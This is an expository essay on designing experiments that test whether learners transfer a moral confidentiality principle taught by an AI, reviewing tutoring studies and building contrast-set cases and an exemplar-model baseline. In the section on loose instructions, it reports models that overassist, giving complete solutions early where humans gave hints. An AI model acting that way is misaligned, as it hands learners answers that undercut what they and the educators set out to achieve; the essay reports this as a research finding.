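Other people have learned less, or done worse, after an AI gave them answers. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), summarised by He and colleagues, high-school students practised mathematics with an AI chatbot. An unrestricted version gave complete solutions, and its users did worse once they lost access to it. A guarded version withheld the answers and avoided much of this harm. This doesn't show that the guarded version taught more than ordinary practice, so the result is better evidence against giving students solutions than for any particular way of withholding them.

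In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied learners who could choose their own kind of help. They gave 111 people an endgame puzzle from the board game Othello and a chat assistant to discuss it with. The assistant had access to the best next move and was instructed to act as a coach, but it could give the answer if someone asked. Another 100 people played without an assistant. Both groups then played two related puzzles alone.

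Players who had the assistant during the first puzzle did clearly better on it, finishing with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for the others. On the later, unaided puzzles, their advantage was 0.25 discs, with a confidence interval from −0.58 to +1.09. So the experiment found no reliable transfer effect, though it can't rule out a gain of about one disc. The players who had used the assistant still rated their success on the unaided puzzles more highly than the others did. If Ines reports after her evening with the AI that she now feels able to judge such cases alone, her report is a reason to test whether she can, but it can't replace the test.

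Results varied with how players used the assistant. Players who explained their thinking more often, for example by saying which square they were considering and why, later played better alone. Those who more often asked what to do next played worse alone, although they had done better while they had the assistant. Players who explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages ended up 1.8 discs ahead of people who had never had an assistant.

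These are correlations, because Li and colleagues did not tell anyone how to talk to the assistant. People who like to reason through a problem may both think aloud and play well. Three measures of skill from before the assistant became available did not explain the pattern, but they were unlikely to capture a general willingness to engage with the board. The researchers did show experimentally that the assistant gave the next move more often when they rewrote real messages as direct requests for it.

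An experimenter can lose control of the format of a moral lesson if she tells the AI only to discuss each case. A learner who writes "the children could catch it, so maybe the doctor should warn someone" may get quite a different lesson from one who writes "just tell me what she should do". The experimenter needs to tell the AI which format to keep to, even when the learner pushes for something else, and then read the transcripts to check whether it did.

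An AI with only loose instructions may also drift towards telling students the answer. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had four language models watch a simulated student work through problems in mathematics, programming and brain teasers. Each model could step in once. On average the models did so in 90% of cases, after seeing less than a fifth of the student's reasoning. People given the same task on some of the brain teasers waited longer, and tended to give hints where the models gave complete solutions. The models' help did not reliably improve the student's answers to related new problems. The student was itself a small language model, so that last result is weak evidence about human learning. But the study is fairly direct evidence of what these models do when they have to decide how much to help.

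### Questions before any verdict

The obvious remedy is to have the AI ask questions first. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) tried this with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. The pupils used Eedi, an online maths platform. When they got the first question of a unit wrong, they received a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. The researchers instructed LearnLM to ask questions that would lead pupils to find their own mistakes. A human tutor checked each of LearnLM's messages and could rewrite it before the pupil saw it.

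The pupils then tried the same question again, and later met the first question of the next unit, on a new topic. Their results are a good illustration of how much the choice of test matters:

| Help the pupil received | Correct on the same question | Correct on the next topic's first question |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

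Human tutoring was almost 26 percentage points better than a hint on the same question, but less than five points better on the next topic. Someone who saw only the same-question results would greatly overestimate how much of the benefit carried over to the next topic. One might make the same mistake with Ines's ten agreements.

The most encouraging figure is LearnLM's advantage of 5.5 points over human tutors on the next topic. Its 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so the true difference could be zero or slightly negative. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. They called the trial exploratory, and the companies involved were testing their own model and platform.

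Even a firm advantage would not show that asking questions was the cause. The trial had no version of LearnLM that explained the answer straight away, and the human tutors were free to ask questions as well. Every LearnLM session also involved a human tutor, so the result reflects the model and tutor working together. These tutors rewrote or edited about a quarter of the messages, most commonly because the questions sometimes went on after the pupil had lost patience. One tutor recalled pupils who already had the answer and wanted to leave while the model was still asking how they had found it. Ines might also want to stop if the AI asked a fifth question about a case she had settled after the first.

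Asking learners to explain their reasoning has broader support. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which such prompts moderately improved learning. An AI can easily do this in a moral lesson by asking the learner for a verdict and a reason before giving its own. But if the AI never gives a verdict, the learner may finish with a principle of her own, and she would then get a low fidelity score because she reasoned independently.

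### Comparing paired cases

The evidence for teaching with pairs of cases comes from research without AI. In Catrambone and Holyoak's study, comparing two stories helped students solve the radiation problem, but the benefit was gone a week later and returned only with a third story and more guidance. One pair of clinic cases at the end of a lesson is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Pairs of cases suit the confidentiality principle because they can isolate one condition. The children are in danger in both versions of the nursery case, but only the second has a gentler way to protect them. Sofia, who has learned "disclose if the harm is serious", would give the same answer to both and find out that the AI does not, which she could not have learned from the original twelve cases.

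A learner could still draw the wrong rule from a single pair of cases. In the first version the patient refuses to cooperate, and in the second he agrees to stay at home, so they could conclude that stubborn patients lose their right to confidentiality. A third version would help. The patient still refuses, but the doctor can certify him unfit for work without naming his illness, and the nursery sends home anyone with such a certificate. The doctor should now keep his diagnosis to herself.

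If only the learners in the paired lesson see cases where one condition holds without the other, they may do better because they saw more informative cases. The experimenter can rule out this explanation by giving every group the same cases and asking only one group to compare them, as Catrambone and Holyoak did with their stories.

### Why the results differ

The trainees with the lung scans learned from an AI that gave answers, the Othello players on average did not, and the mathematics students did worse. These results seem to conflict, but the researchers measured different things, as the table shows.

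| Study | Lesson | Compared with | Later test without the AI or teacher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues | Article and discussion on eating meat | The same on charity | Food purchases over several weeks | 45% contained meat, against 52% |
| He and colleagues, first experiment | Ten scans with the AI's full output | The same scans without it | 30 new scans, after the workshop | 71.0% correct, against 67.8% |
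| He and colleagues, second experiment | Ten scans with outline and probability only | The same scans without them | The last 15 of 30 new scans | 82.4% correct, against 77.8% |
| He and colleagues, second experiment | 15 scans judged with the AI's full output | 15 scans judged alone | The next 15 scans | 87.7% correct, against 77.8% |
| LearnLM Team | Supervised AI that asks questions | A human tutor | First question on the next topic | 66.2% correct, against 60.7% |
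| Li and colleagues | One Othello puzzle with an assistant | The same puzzle alone | Two related puzzles, in the same study | 0.25 discs more |

One difference is what the AI left for people to do. He and colleagues point out that people can copy a complete solution to a mathematics problem without looking at the problem, whereas their trainees always had the scan in front of them and had to make the final diagnosis. They also offered prizes to the most accurate 3%, which may have kept the trainees' attention on the scans. This explanation fits the Othello results quite well, since the players who mostly asked for moves could play them without studying the board. But He and colleagues did not measure how hard their trainees were thinking, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

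The amount of practice differed too. The trainees saw ten or fifteen annotated scans, while the Othello players had help with a single puzzle. A player might need several games to see which squares are dangerous, however well the assistant explains them. The hospital AI also read the same kind of scan in the lesson and the test, whereas the pupils in the LearnLM trial moved on to a new topic. A small effect on a test unlike the lesson may reflect more learning than a larger effect on a test similar to it, so the last column is not a sound basis for ranking the studies.

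The moral lesson most resembles the first Othello puzzle when the learner asks for a verdict and accepts it. It resembles the 15 assisted scans when she has all the facts, sees what the AI thinks and still has to decide. This evidence favors the second approach, in which the AI can share its verdict as long as the learner has a task of her own in every case.

### Where the comparison with moral teaching breaks down

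All the AI studies used tasks with known answers. Surgery or three years of follow-up had established which nodules were malignant, a computer had worked out the best Othello moves, and the mathematics questions had one correct option each. Having known answers affects the scoring, what an AI can teach, and what counts as having learned it.

The AI classified 25 of the 30 test scans correctly. A trainee who picked up a mistaken habit from it would lose marks, because her answers were marked against hospital records, but the same habit would raise a fidelity score. Trainees overruled the AI's wrong classifications 76% of the time, which counted in their favour in the hospital but would have lowered a fidelity score. A format that makes people follow the AI more closely could therefore look like the best way to teach when judged by fidelity, though it might have done worse in the hospital.

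Teaching through questions raises a related problem. LearnLM received the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, and could steer the conversation towards a correction that the pupil could check. Suppose a learner says that the nurse should report the patient who confessed to stealing from the coffee fund. The AI can ask whether anyone faces serious harm, and then whether a confidence matters if nobody does. These questions lead to the principle, but the learner has no independent way to check whether her answer was wrong, and it may not have been. We probably can't learn from evidence about algebra whether she would come away understanding confidences better or just sensing which answer the AI was steering her towards.

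Most people also come to a moral lesson with opinions on subjects such as secrets, meat and money, whereas a novice at reading lung scans has little reason to resist being told what a malignant nodule looks like. In the Riverside experiment, students in the charity groups read an article by Singer, who argues that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save lives. Afterwards they were less inclined than the meat groups to say that they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the argument may have provoked resistance, or that the students now had a clearer idea of how much they would have to give up. Nobody asked the students about their plans beforehand, so it is uncertain how much the lesson changed those plans. But a moral lesson could push some people away from its conclusion, and the average across all learners might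 then show no effect.

Other findings depend less on whether a question has a right answer. People can perform better while using an AI but learn little from it, and they can overestimate how much they have retained. How a learner asks for help can also change what the AI teaches her. It would be surprising if these findings held for board games but not for moral advice, where asking for a verdict is just as easy. The ranking of the four formats is much less certain, because no result above shows that questions or pairs work better than a verdict with reasons when the subject is moral.

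An experimenter could begin with that comparison. One group would get the AI's verdict with reasons, which is a natural baseline because Ines got the same. The other group would see the same cases and reasons, but would have to commit to a verdict on each case before seeing the AI's answer. Their first verdicts would also show what they thought beforehand, which is useful for anyone who starts out disagreeing with the AI. However, some people may defend a verdict once they have given it, and learn less from the explanation.

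## Writing test cases from near to far

No matter how the AI teaches, the examiner needs new cases on which Petra, Malik and Sofia would disagree. To write them, she lists the principle's structural features and combines them in every possible way. She writes matched versions of each story that differ in one fact, then writes more stories that are increasingly different from the lesson.

The structural features of the confidentiality principle are its two conditions, serious harm and the lack of a less intrusive remedy. Each condition can be met or not, which makes four combinations, and the lesson covered only two. The table gives the verdicts in all four for Petra, Sofia and Oskar, a newcomer who never reveals a secret.

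| | Nothing less intrusive would work | Something less intrusive would work |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious harm** | Petra: disclose. Sofia: disclose. Oskar: silence. | Petra: silence. Sofia: disclose. Oskar: silence. |
| **No serious harm** | All three: silence. | All three: silence. |

Sofia departs from the principle only in the top right cell, and Oskar only in the top left. If each cell has the same number of cases, both score 75%. That total makes them both look as if they have learned most of the lesson, although Oskar may have ignored it completely. Someone who discloses whenever nothing gentler would work also scores 75%, with all the errors in the bottom left cell. The examiner therefore has to report the score for each cell separately, even if she also calculates a total.

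Each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of cells, so a principle with four conditions has sixteen. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) had four such factors and used a standard design that tests only eight of the sixteen combinations. That design would be risky here because researchers using it cannot separate the joint effect of two conditions from the joint effect of the other two, and a principle that requires two things at once depends on a joint effect.

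### Changing one fact at a time

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommended matched versions for testing language software. They worried that a program could do well on a dataset by using a simple rule that happened to fit it, much as Sofia does. They proposed listing what the dataset was meant to test, then editing test items slightly so that the right answer changed. In one item, the program judges whether a caption about two chow dogs is true of a picture. Changing "two" to "three" makes the caption false. Across ten datasets, programs did worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25% in some cases.

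The same method works for the confidentiality principle. Suppose a cook at an office canteen tells a nurse at a travel clinic, in confidence, that he will keep working although he has typhoid. He will be infectious for another week and could kill someone who eats his food. The canteen rejects sick notes that give no reason. Under the principle, the nurse should tell the canteen. If the canteen accepts such notes, she can keep him out of the kitchen without naming his illness, so she should stay silent. If he instead has a stomach bug that would give a customer mild cramps for a day, she should stay silent whether or not the canteen accepts the notes. These two small edits produce four versions, one for each cell.

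The clinic, the canteen and the cook's stubbornness stay the same in all four versions. A learner who judges by any of these, or by an old case the story reminds them of, will give every version the same verdict. If Malik thinks of the nursery worker with tuberculosis, he will disclose in all four and be right in only one. The examiner would then know that he had ignored both conditions, but not which detail he had used instead.

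Gardner and colleagues also suggest counting a set of versions as passed only if every answer in it is right. Sofia and Oskar would then drop from 75% to zero, because each gets one version of every story wrong. But even occasional slips lower this score considerably. Someone who applies the principle correctly 90% of the time, with independent slips, would pass only about 66% of the stories. Gardner and colleagues also say that tests can show that something is wrong with a program but can't prove that everything is right. Similarly, a learner who passes may still be using a rule that would fail on a version that wasn't tested.

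Philosophers use matched cases too, and one of their disputes shows why a single pair is not enough. James Rachels, whose article on meat the Riverside students read, described two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One does so, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Rachels thought neither was morally worse, and concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die cannot matter in cases of euthanasia either. According to *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Shelly Kagan, who wrote *The additive fallacy* (1988), objects that such arguments rely on an unstated assumption that value is additive, meaning that a fact makes the same difference wherever it appears. That assumption fails for the confidentiality principle, because the canteen's policy on sick notes decides the verdict when the cook has typhoid but makes no difference when he has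 a stomach bug. An examiner who varied the policy only in the stomach-bug story might conclude that Petra pays no attention to gentler remedies.

The edits should also be similar in size, or learners may respond to length. This is easy to get wrong. In one collection used in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), the two versions of a moral sentence differed by an average of 4.2 tokens (words or parts of words). The average was 7.7 in the pairs the researchers added for comparison, which were about etiquette and other non-moral norms.

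A few control versions that change only a surface feature would show whether learners react even to morally irrelevant edits. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) contains instructions for writing them with an AI. The AI must change exactly one morally irrelevant detail, such as the weather, alter no more than 10% of the text, and keep relationships, intentions and outcomes the same.

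Matched versions have a drawback when the test-takers are people, because they remember what they have read. Someone who reads the typhoid story twice, once with each policy on sick notes, can see what changed and guess that it matters. The examiner can shuffle the cases, keep versions of the same story well apart and stop learners from going back to earlier answers. She can also separately analyse answers to the first version of each story that each learner saw, since the learner had no other version to compare it with.

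### Three distances and twenty-four cases

The story about the cook is close to the lesson, so the examiner also needs more distant stories. She needs all four cells at every distance. If every distant story called for silence, for example, Oskar would seem to improve with distance. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) makes the same point in a proposed protocol for testing what people learn from AI fact-checking tools. Trattner separates a claim's truth from its distance from the practice claims, because a misleading claim isn't necessarily a distant one. Trattner also asks for several distinct claims at each distance, because repeated judgments of one claim don't show how people would judge others.

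Two stories at each of three distances, each in four versions, make 24 cases. The table outlines one story for each distance.

| Distance | Story | Serious harm, or not | Gentler remedy, or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near: another clinic | A cook tells a nurse that he will keep working while he is ill | He has typhoid, or a mild stomach bug | The canteen accepts sick notes without a reason, or rejects them |
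| Intermediate: a workplace | A lift mechanic tells a colleague that he signed for repairs he never made, and refuses to go back | He skipped the brakes, or the lights in the buttons | The colleague has a key and can do the repair, or has no key |
| Far: sealed records | An archivist reads papers that a family deposited on a promise of fifty years' secrecy. The family's factory buried metal where a school is about to dig a well, and the family won't release her from the promise | The metal is lead, which would poison pupils, or iron, which would stain the washbasins | The county tests wells for metals on request, or only for germs |

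The near story, about a nurse, stays within medicine and changes almost none of the nine dimensions in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* The lift story changes the knowledge domain. The archive story does too, and it also increases the memory demands, because nothing in the text, such as someone whispering a secret to a friend, brings the lesson to mind. According to *Transfer*, a review written for biology teachers, a student has to recognise that earlier knowledge is relevant, recall it accurately and then apply it. The first step is easy in the near story but hard in the archive story.

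The other dimensions depend on how the examiner runs the test. A story about a lift shaft does not change the physical context if the learner reads it at the same desk as before, and a story about fifty years of secrecy does not change the temporal context. The examiner should therefore give all 24 cases in the same session. If she saved the archive story for a month later, she could not tell whether a low score came from the story's subject or from the delay.

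Researchers also disagree about what counts as "far". Trattner calls a claim far when it requires the same strategy in a different domain, and by that definition the lift story would also be far.

In the second story at each distance, the person with the secret should be cooperative. A patient might sincerely promise to stay at home, but have such severe memory loss that he will forget within the hour. Someone who discloses only when the person with the secret is stubborn would then score 50%. Two stories at each distance are very few, so one odd story could look like an effect of distance.

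### When an edit brings in another moral reason

An edit that seems to change one fact can change the moral problem in another way. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people rated short descriptions of behaviour and slightly reworded versions of them. A person who always pays off debts "before buying things for themselves" got an average rating of 2.56. When the researchers changed the ending to "before buying food for their children", the average fell to −0.32. The edit changed what the person put off buying, but it also brought in a parent's duty to feed their children. Raters agreed less about the new version, with the standard deviation rising from 1.46 to 2.34.

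Readers may also infer facts that a case never mentions. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) give the example that calling a country "a democracy" affects where people believe it is. Similarly, a reader might infer from the canteen's policy of rejecting sick notes that give no reason that it would also sack a cook with typhoid, and so advise silence to protect his job. The examiner would count this as a failure to apply the principle, though the reader was responding to a harm she had suggested by accident. To prevent this, she could state in all four versions that the canteen keeps sick cooks on full pay.

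Authors are likely to miss unintended differences between versions of a story because they know which fact they meant to change. Blind raters, who know neither the principle nor the cell each case belongs to, can find them. Each rater should read only one version of a story. The examiner asks raters how serious the harm is, what could prevent it short of disclosure, and what else the nurse should consider. The story needs rewriting if the average seriousness rating changes when the author edited only the sick-note policy, or if raters list "he could lose his job" for just one version.

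Raters may also think of remedies that the author missed. In the version of the lift story where the colleague has no key, someone may point out that she could borrow one from the manager without saying why. That would move the case into another cell, and a learner who noticed this would lose a mark for a good answer. To rule this out, the author could add that the manager hands out keys only for listed jobs.

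Having an AI do the rating would be quicker, but its ratings may be unreliable. GPT-4o-mini rated the original sentence about debts 3.7 and the reworded version 3.81, missing what the human raters saw. Newer models may well do better, but the examiner would have to check their ratings against people's first.

### When the principle does not cover the case

A distant case may also fall outside the principle. The archive story is within its scope because the archive promised to keep the family's secret. Suppose instead that a court had sealed the records to protect a witness. Then the archivist has made no promise, and she would have to defy the court to warn the school. The lesson dealt only with what patients told their doctors, so a learner could reasonably decide that the rule didn't apply and judge the case on other grounds. If the learner's verdict differed from the answer key, it would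 count as a failure to transfer in a fidelity score. But if the principle implies no verdict on the case, the learner's answer can be neither faithful nor unfaithful to it, so the recorded failure isn't evidence about transfer.

To catch this, the examiner can give the written principle to a second group of blind raters, who choose "disclose", "stay silent" or "the principle does not settle this" for each case. If many choose the third option, or they split between the first two, the case should be left out of the test. If people can't agree on what the principle implies while reading it, their answers can't be used to mark someone who has to remember it.

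They should answer in the same format as the learners. RIET Lab gave twelve AI models moral principles to apply. Its follow-up experiments suggested that a large share of their low scores came from the answer format and the framing of the task, not from an inability to reason. A question whose format or framing confuses people would likewise lower the learners' scores at every distance.

Seriousness comes in degrees, which creates a similar problem for cases in the middle. If the cook's illness would put a customer in bed for four days, Petra and the AI might follow the same principle but disagree about whether that is serious. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) raises one quantity in five steps. For example, the price of an add-on goes from a trivial fee to half of a customer's monthly pension. Each step has five wordings, to separate the effect of the amount from the effect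 of the phrasing. An examiner could build a similar series to find where a learner draws the line. For the 24 cases, it is safer to stay near the two ends of the range.

A pilot group judges the cases exactly as the learners will, but without having had the lesson. Trattner recommends piloting to find items that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong. Even without the lesson, most people would probably report the cook with typhoid when nothing else would keep him out of the kitchen, so that version leaves little room for improvement. The examiner cannot drop it, because it belongs to the only cell where Oskar goes wrong. She should expect more of the lesson's effect to appear where the canteen accepts the notes, since people who haven't had the lesson may be too quick to disclose there.

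### Stories that have done the learner's work

All the stories so far also have too few irrelevant details. The one about the cook is only a few sentences long, and nearly all of them bear on the verdict. A reader who learned nothing from the AI might still suspect that the policy on sick notes matters, because there is no other reason to mention it.

An extended version of a study of AI models, *Discerning What Matters* (2025), lists the ways short vignettes make morally relevant facts easy to find. Their writers keep only details whose moral importance is obvious and use loaded words such as "steal" and "lie". They present the situation as an explicit dilemma, leave out distractions such as the weather, and rely on the reader's expectation that whatever a story mentions is relevant. Short vignettes therefore don't test whether a learner can find the relevant facts for herself.

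The omission may matter a lot. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) had people compare answers from six AI models with answers from members of the public. On twelve published vignettes, four of the models did better than the public at identifying the morally important features. On twelve new stories that mixed those features with irrelevant detail, none did better and three did worse. However, the two sets of stories also differed in other ways, and the researchers selected the best of several human answers to each story, which raised the human standard.

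Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), from the same group, reached a more optimistic conclusion in a later study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They added distractions to 1,000 cases and found that eight newer models listed much the same moral features with and without them. The models' average scores for similarity in meaning ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for answers to unrelated cases. The researchers acknowledge that a model that gave the same vague list for every case would also look stable. Neither study measured how much distractions hinder people, so the examiner has to find that out herself.

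To test whether learners notice the relevant facts on their own, a test writer can add a long version of each case. For example, a cook might arrive ten minutes before a clinic closes, with a box of pastries for the receptionist, to ask about vaccinations for a trip to Lisbon. He complains about the new ovens and the parking at the canteen where he works, and mentions that the canteen now takes sick notes without asking for a reason, which saved his sister a lot of trouble in the spring. The reader learns only later that he has typhoid and is working tomorrow. If half the learners, chosen at random, get the long versions and the rest get the short ones, the difference between their scores shows how much the short versions helped. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise uses both controlled vignettes and reconstructed everyday conflicts in which the relevant information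 is less explicit. The short versions are still useful, because a learner who fails only on the long ones probably knows the principle but misses the facts.

Added details can introduce new moral reasons, so the long versions need blind raters too. In one story from *Discerning What Matters*, Chloe's friend LaDonn admits to having once slept with the boyfriend of their friend Danielle, and asks Chloe not to tell her. The story also mentions that Chloe hears cars outside her window and follows the teachings of her local church. The cars are morally irrelevant, but some readers will think that her church's teachings bear on what she should do. In the later study, two experts checked a sample of 30 cases and agreed almost completely that the added details were irrelevant. For the cook's story, one group of raters could read the short version and another the long version, and both could rate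 the harm and the possible remedies. If the ratings match but readers of the long version take longer to find the sick-note policy, or miss it more often, the added detail is working as intended.

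## Checking that new cases are not training cases in disguise

A test case can contain only new sentences and still feel familiar to the reader. Suppose a swimming teacher with infectious tuberculosis tells his doctor that he will neither take his medicine nor stay away from work, and the doctor can protect the children in his classes only by telling the teacher's employer. The lesson did not include a swimming teacher, but Malik may think of the nursery worker, remember that the AI advised the doctor to report him, and give the same advice again. His verdict would be right, but it would not distinguish him from Petra.

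*Transfer in Learning New Vocabulary* says that telling such learners apart is an important challenge for research on transfer. To rule out Malik's method, verdict memory, the examiner has to work out what answer it would give in each of her 24 cases before anyone takes the test.

### Judging by stored examples

The generalized context model, a precise psychological model that Robert Nosofsky proposed in 1986, describes how someone like Malik might reach a verdict. It assumes that people store individual examples in memory and classify new things by their similarity to those examples, as *The generalized context model* (2012) explains. Someone who remembers enough examples of sparrows and gulls can recognise a thrush as a bird without knowing a definition of "bird".

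To apply the model, one first measures the distance *d* between the new item and each stored example. In the simplest version, this is the number of features on which they differ. Each distance is converted to a similarity, exp(−*d*), so a perfect match has a similarity of 1 and each difference divides the similarity by about 2.7. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky writes that this steep decline appears to describe people's judgments accurately. The probability of a verdict is the new item's total similarity to the examples with that verdict, divided by its total similarity to all the examples.

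Suppose the examiner describes each case by five surface features: who hears the secret, where the patient might infect people, who those people are, how the patient behaves and which illness he has. Her new case is about a nursery worker with whooping cough, which can kill small children. Like the man with tuberculosis, he refuses to stay at home or warn his employer. But the nursery sends home anyone with a medical certificate, and his doctor can write one without naming the illness. Under the principle, the doctor should therefore keep his secret.

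On the surface, this case differs from the tuberculosis case only in the illness. It differs in four features from the case of the patient with a cold who plans to go to his sister's birthday dinner, where the AI advised silence. If Malik remembers just these two cases, the new case has a similarity of exp(−1) = 0.368 to the "disclose" case and exp(−4) = 0.018 to the "keep" case. The model predicts that he will recommend disclosure with probability

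0.368 / (0.368 + 0.018) ≈ 0.95.

Petra would recommend silence. The examiner should include discriminating cases like this one, meaning test cases where the principle, verdict memory and a shortcut do not all lead to the same verdict. The swimming teacher case is not discriminating, because Petra, Malik and Sofia would all tell his employer.

The figure of 0.95 depends on some simplifications. It counts only two of the twelve cases Malik heard. If each of the other ten differs from the new case in four features, including them lowers the probability to 0.81. The full model also has an attention weight for each feature and a sensitivity setting that controls how quickly similarity declines with distance. Halving the sensitivity in the two-case calculation gives 0.82, and doubling it gives more than 0.99. *Similarity-Dissimilarity Competition in Disjunctive Classification Tasks* used the simple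 version to rank a set of classification problems and found that the full model gave the same order. The examiner can therefore put more trust in which verdict the model favours than in the exact probability.

The calculation also leaves out the two conditions that decide the case. The model predicts that Malik would do only slightly better if he noticed them. The table gives his probability of recommending disclosure in four versions of the new case, first if he ignores the conditions and then if he treats each as one more feature.

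| Version of the case | Principle | Malik ignores the conditions | Malik counts them as features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm, no gentler remedy | Disclose | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Serious harm, gentler remedy | Keep | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| No serious harm, no gentler remedy | Keep | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| No serious harm, gentler remedy | Keep | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Noticing the conditions makes no difference in the two middle rows. Every training case met both conditions or neither, so a version that meets only one is equally far from both kinds of training case.

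If the training cases had instead covered all four combinations and Malik attended only to the two conditions, the model would favour the right verdict every time, even though he had stored only examples. Nosofsky and Johansen report that such models account very well for many results that had seemed to show people abstracting rules. A good score therefore can't settle whether Petra has learned a general statement or is comparing new cases with remembered ones in the right respects. It can show that she isn't going by surface resemblance, which may be enough for someone who only wants to know how she will judge the next case.

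### Rule learners and example learners

Experiments without moral content show that learners differ in this way, and that an ordinary test can miss the difference. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, had 108 students learn how an unknown substance affects arousal. On each of 200 training trials, the students saw a dose, predicted the level of arousal and then saw the correct level. Doses could run from 0 to 100, but training used only doses between 30 and 70. For a third of the students, arousal peaked at a dose of 50 and fell on both sides, and every correct answer in training lay between about 177 and 210. The right answer for a dose of 10 was 77, but a student who had only memorised the training pairs would say about 177, the answer for the nearest training dose.

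The students then judged 45 new doses without feedback. On new doses inside the trained range, they did almost as well as at the end of training, with an average error of 3.2 points on a scale of 250, compared with 2.4 before. Outside the range, 29 of the 36 students with the curved relation continued the curve at both ends and five continued it only at the low end. The other two repeated answers from training. DeLosh and colleagues point out that these differences did not show up in training scores or on new doses inside the range.

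Moral cases have no numerical range, but the lesson covers some combinations of facts and not others. The swimming teacher's case resembles a new dose of 45, because both conditions hold for him, as they did in half of the lesson's cases. The whooping-cough case resembles a dose of 10, because the lesson didn't cover its combination of facts.

Even the students who continued the curve may not have learned its formula. Their predictions outside the trained range were too high on average. The model that best matched the results stores examples and draws a straight line from them when someone asks about a new value. Similarly, a moral learner might remember her cases and work out what they have in common only when she meets a new one. She might be unable to state the rule if the examiner asked for it beforehand.

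*Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (Herzog and Goldwater, 2025) used a test in which following a rule and relying on resemblance give different answers. The task comes from *Individual differences in category learning* (Little and McDaniel, 2014). People learn invented words for animals, which all end in "k", and for plants, which all end in "t". Someone who has learned that "lonsink" is an animal then has to classify "lonsint", which resembles the animal word but has the plant ending. Of the 80 people who had mastered the training words, only 20 reliably followed the rule on new ones. Herzog and Goldwater classified the other 60 as exemplar learners.

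In a number task where the correct answers formed a V, 28 of 71 people had learned a rule, but 12 of those 28 had learned the wrong one, a zigzag that fits the training trials exactly as well as the V. They are in Sofia's position, and a test designed only to catch people who had memorized verdicts would have missed them.

The count of 60 exemplar learners probably overstates how many people preferred to memorise, since it includes everyone who missed the cut-off for being classed as a rule learner. When Herzog and Goldwater asked 44 participants how they had approached the words, 19 said they had looked for a rule and not found one. A learner who answers like Malik may therefore have been trying to find a rule, as Petra did.

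Some people seem more inclined than others to look for rules. McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues (2014), in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, found that people who had worked out the rule in a number task were better at resisting misleading resemblances in a later classification task. Herzog and Goldwater found similar consistency across several tasks, unrelated to working memory. So if most of the examiner's learners answer like Malik, that may be partly because of who signed up and not how the AI taught.

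After the last test case, the examiner can also ask learners to describe as many of the twelve training cases as they can. If someone recalls only two but judges the new cases well, verdict memory is an unlikely explanation. Asking only for the old verdicts would be less useful, because Petra could work them out again from the principle. *Transfer in Learning New Vocabulary* describes a similar pattern in research by Brown and Siegler, in which people estimated the populations of many countries and then learned the true figures for some of them. Their estimates improved for the other countries too. Four months later they had become less accurate about the countries they had studied, but not about the others, so the improvement for the others probably did not depend on remembering individual figures.

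### Ratings, text scores and a simulated learner

The examiner chose the five features in the calculation herself, and learners may notice others. She should therefore ask readers who know neither the principle nor the AI's verdicts to rate how similar each test case is to each of the twelve training cases, and to name the training case that came to mind first. With 24 test cases there are 288 pairs, so each reader would rate only some of them. Readers who knew the principle might call two cases similar because both conditions hold in both, and their ratings would then reflect how Petra sees the cases rather than how Malik does.

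Readers may overlook a borrowed sentence or plot, especially after comparing fifty pairs, but software can catch some of these. A simple program counts shared words, while a more elaborate one uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Trattner recommends checking both wording and meaning, together with human review, to keep paraphrases of practice items out of the test. These checks are especially useful if the same AI wrote the training and test cases, since it may reuse its own plots.

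A case can have a low text score and still resemble the lesson. The archive story shares few words with the tuberculosis case, but in both, someone puts children in danger by refusing to let a secret out. A learner could notice this, remember that the AI favoured disclosure, and recommend it again without considering whether the county would test the well. A high score can be intentional, as with the whooping-cough case, which the examiner wanted to overlap heavily with the tuberculosis case. So the software can only point out pairs, and a person has to decide what to do about them.

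The examiner can then build a simulated learner that relies only on the twelve training verdicts. For each test case, she converts the readers' ratings into distances, applies the formula and records the more probable verdict. She can do this in a spreadsheet. Asking a chatbot to pretend that it has seen only twelve cases would not work, because its answers would also reflect everything else it had learned about confidentiality.

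The simulated learner's score depends on which training cases the stories resemble. Each story has four versions, one that calls for disclosure and three that call for silence. If the small edits between versions don't change the simulated verdict, the learner will get one version right when the story resembles a "disclose" case and three right when it resembles a "keep" case. If all six stories resembled "keep" cases, it would score 75% without knowing the principle. With three stories of each kind, it would score 50% overall and 50% in each of the four cells. The examiner should rewrite her stories until they are close to that balance.

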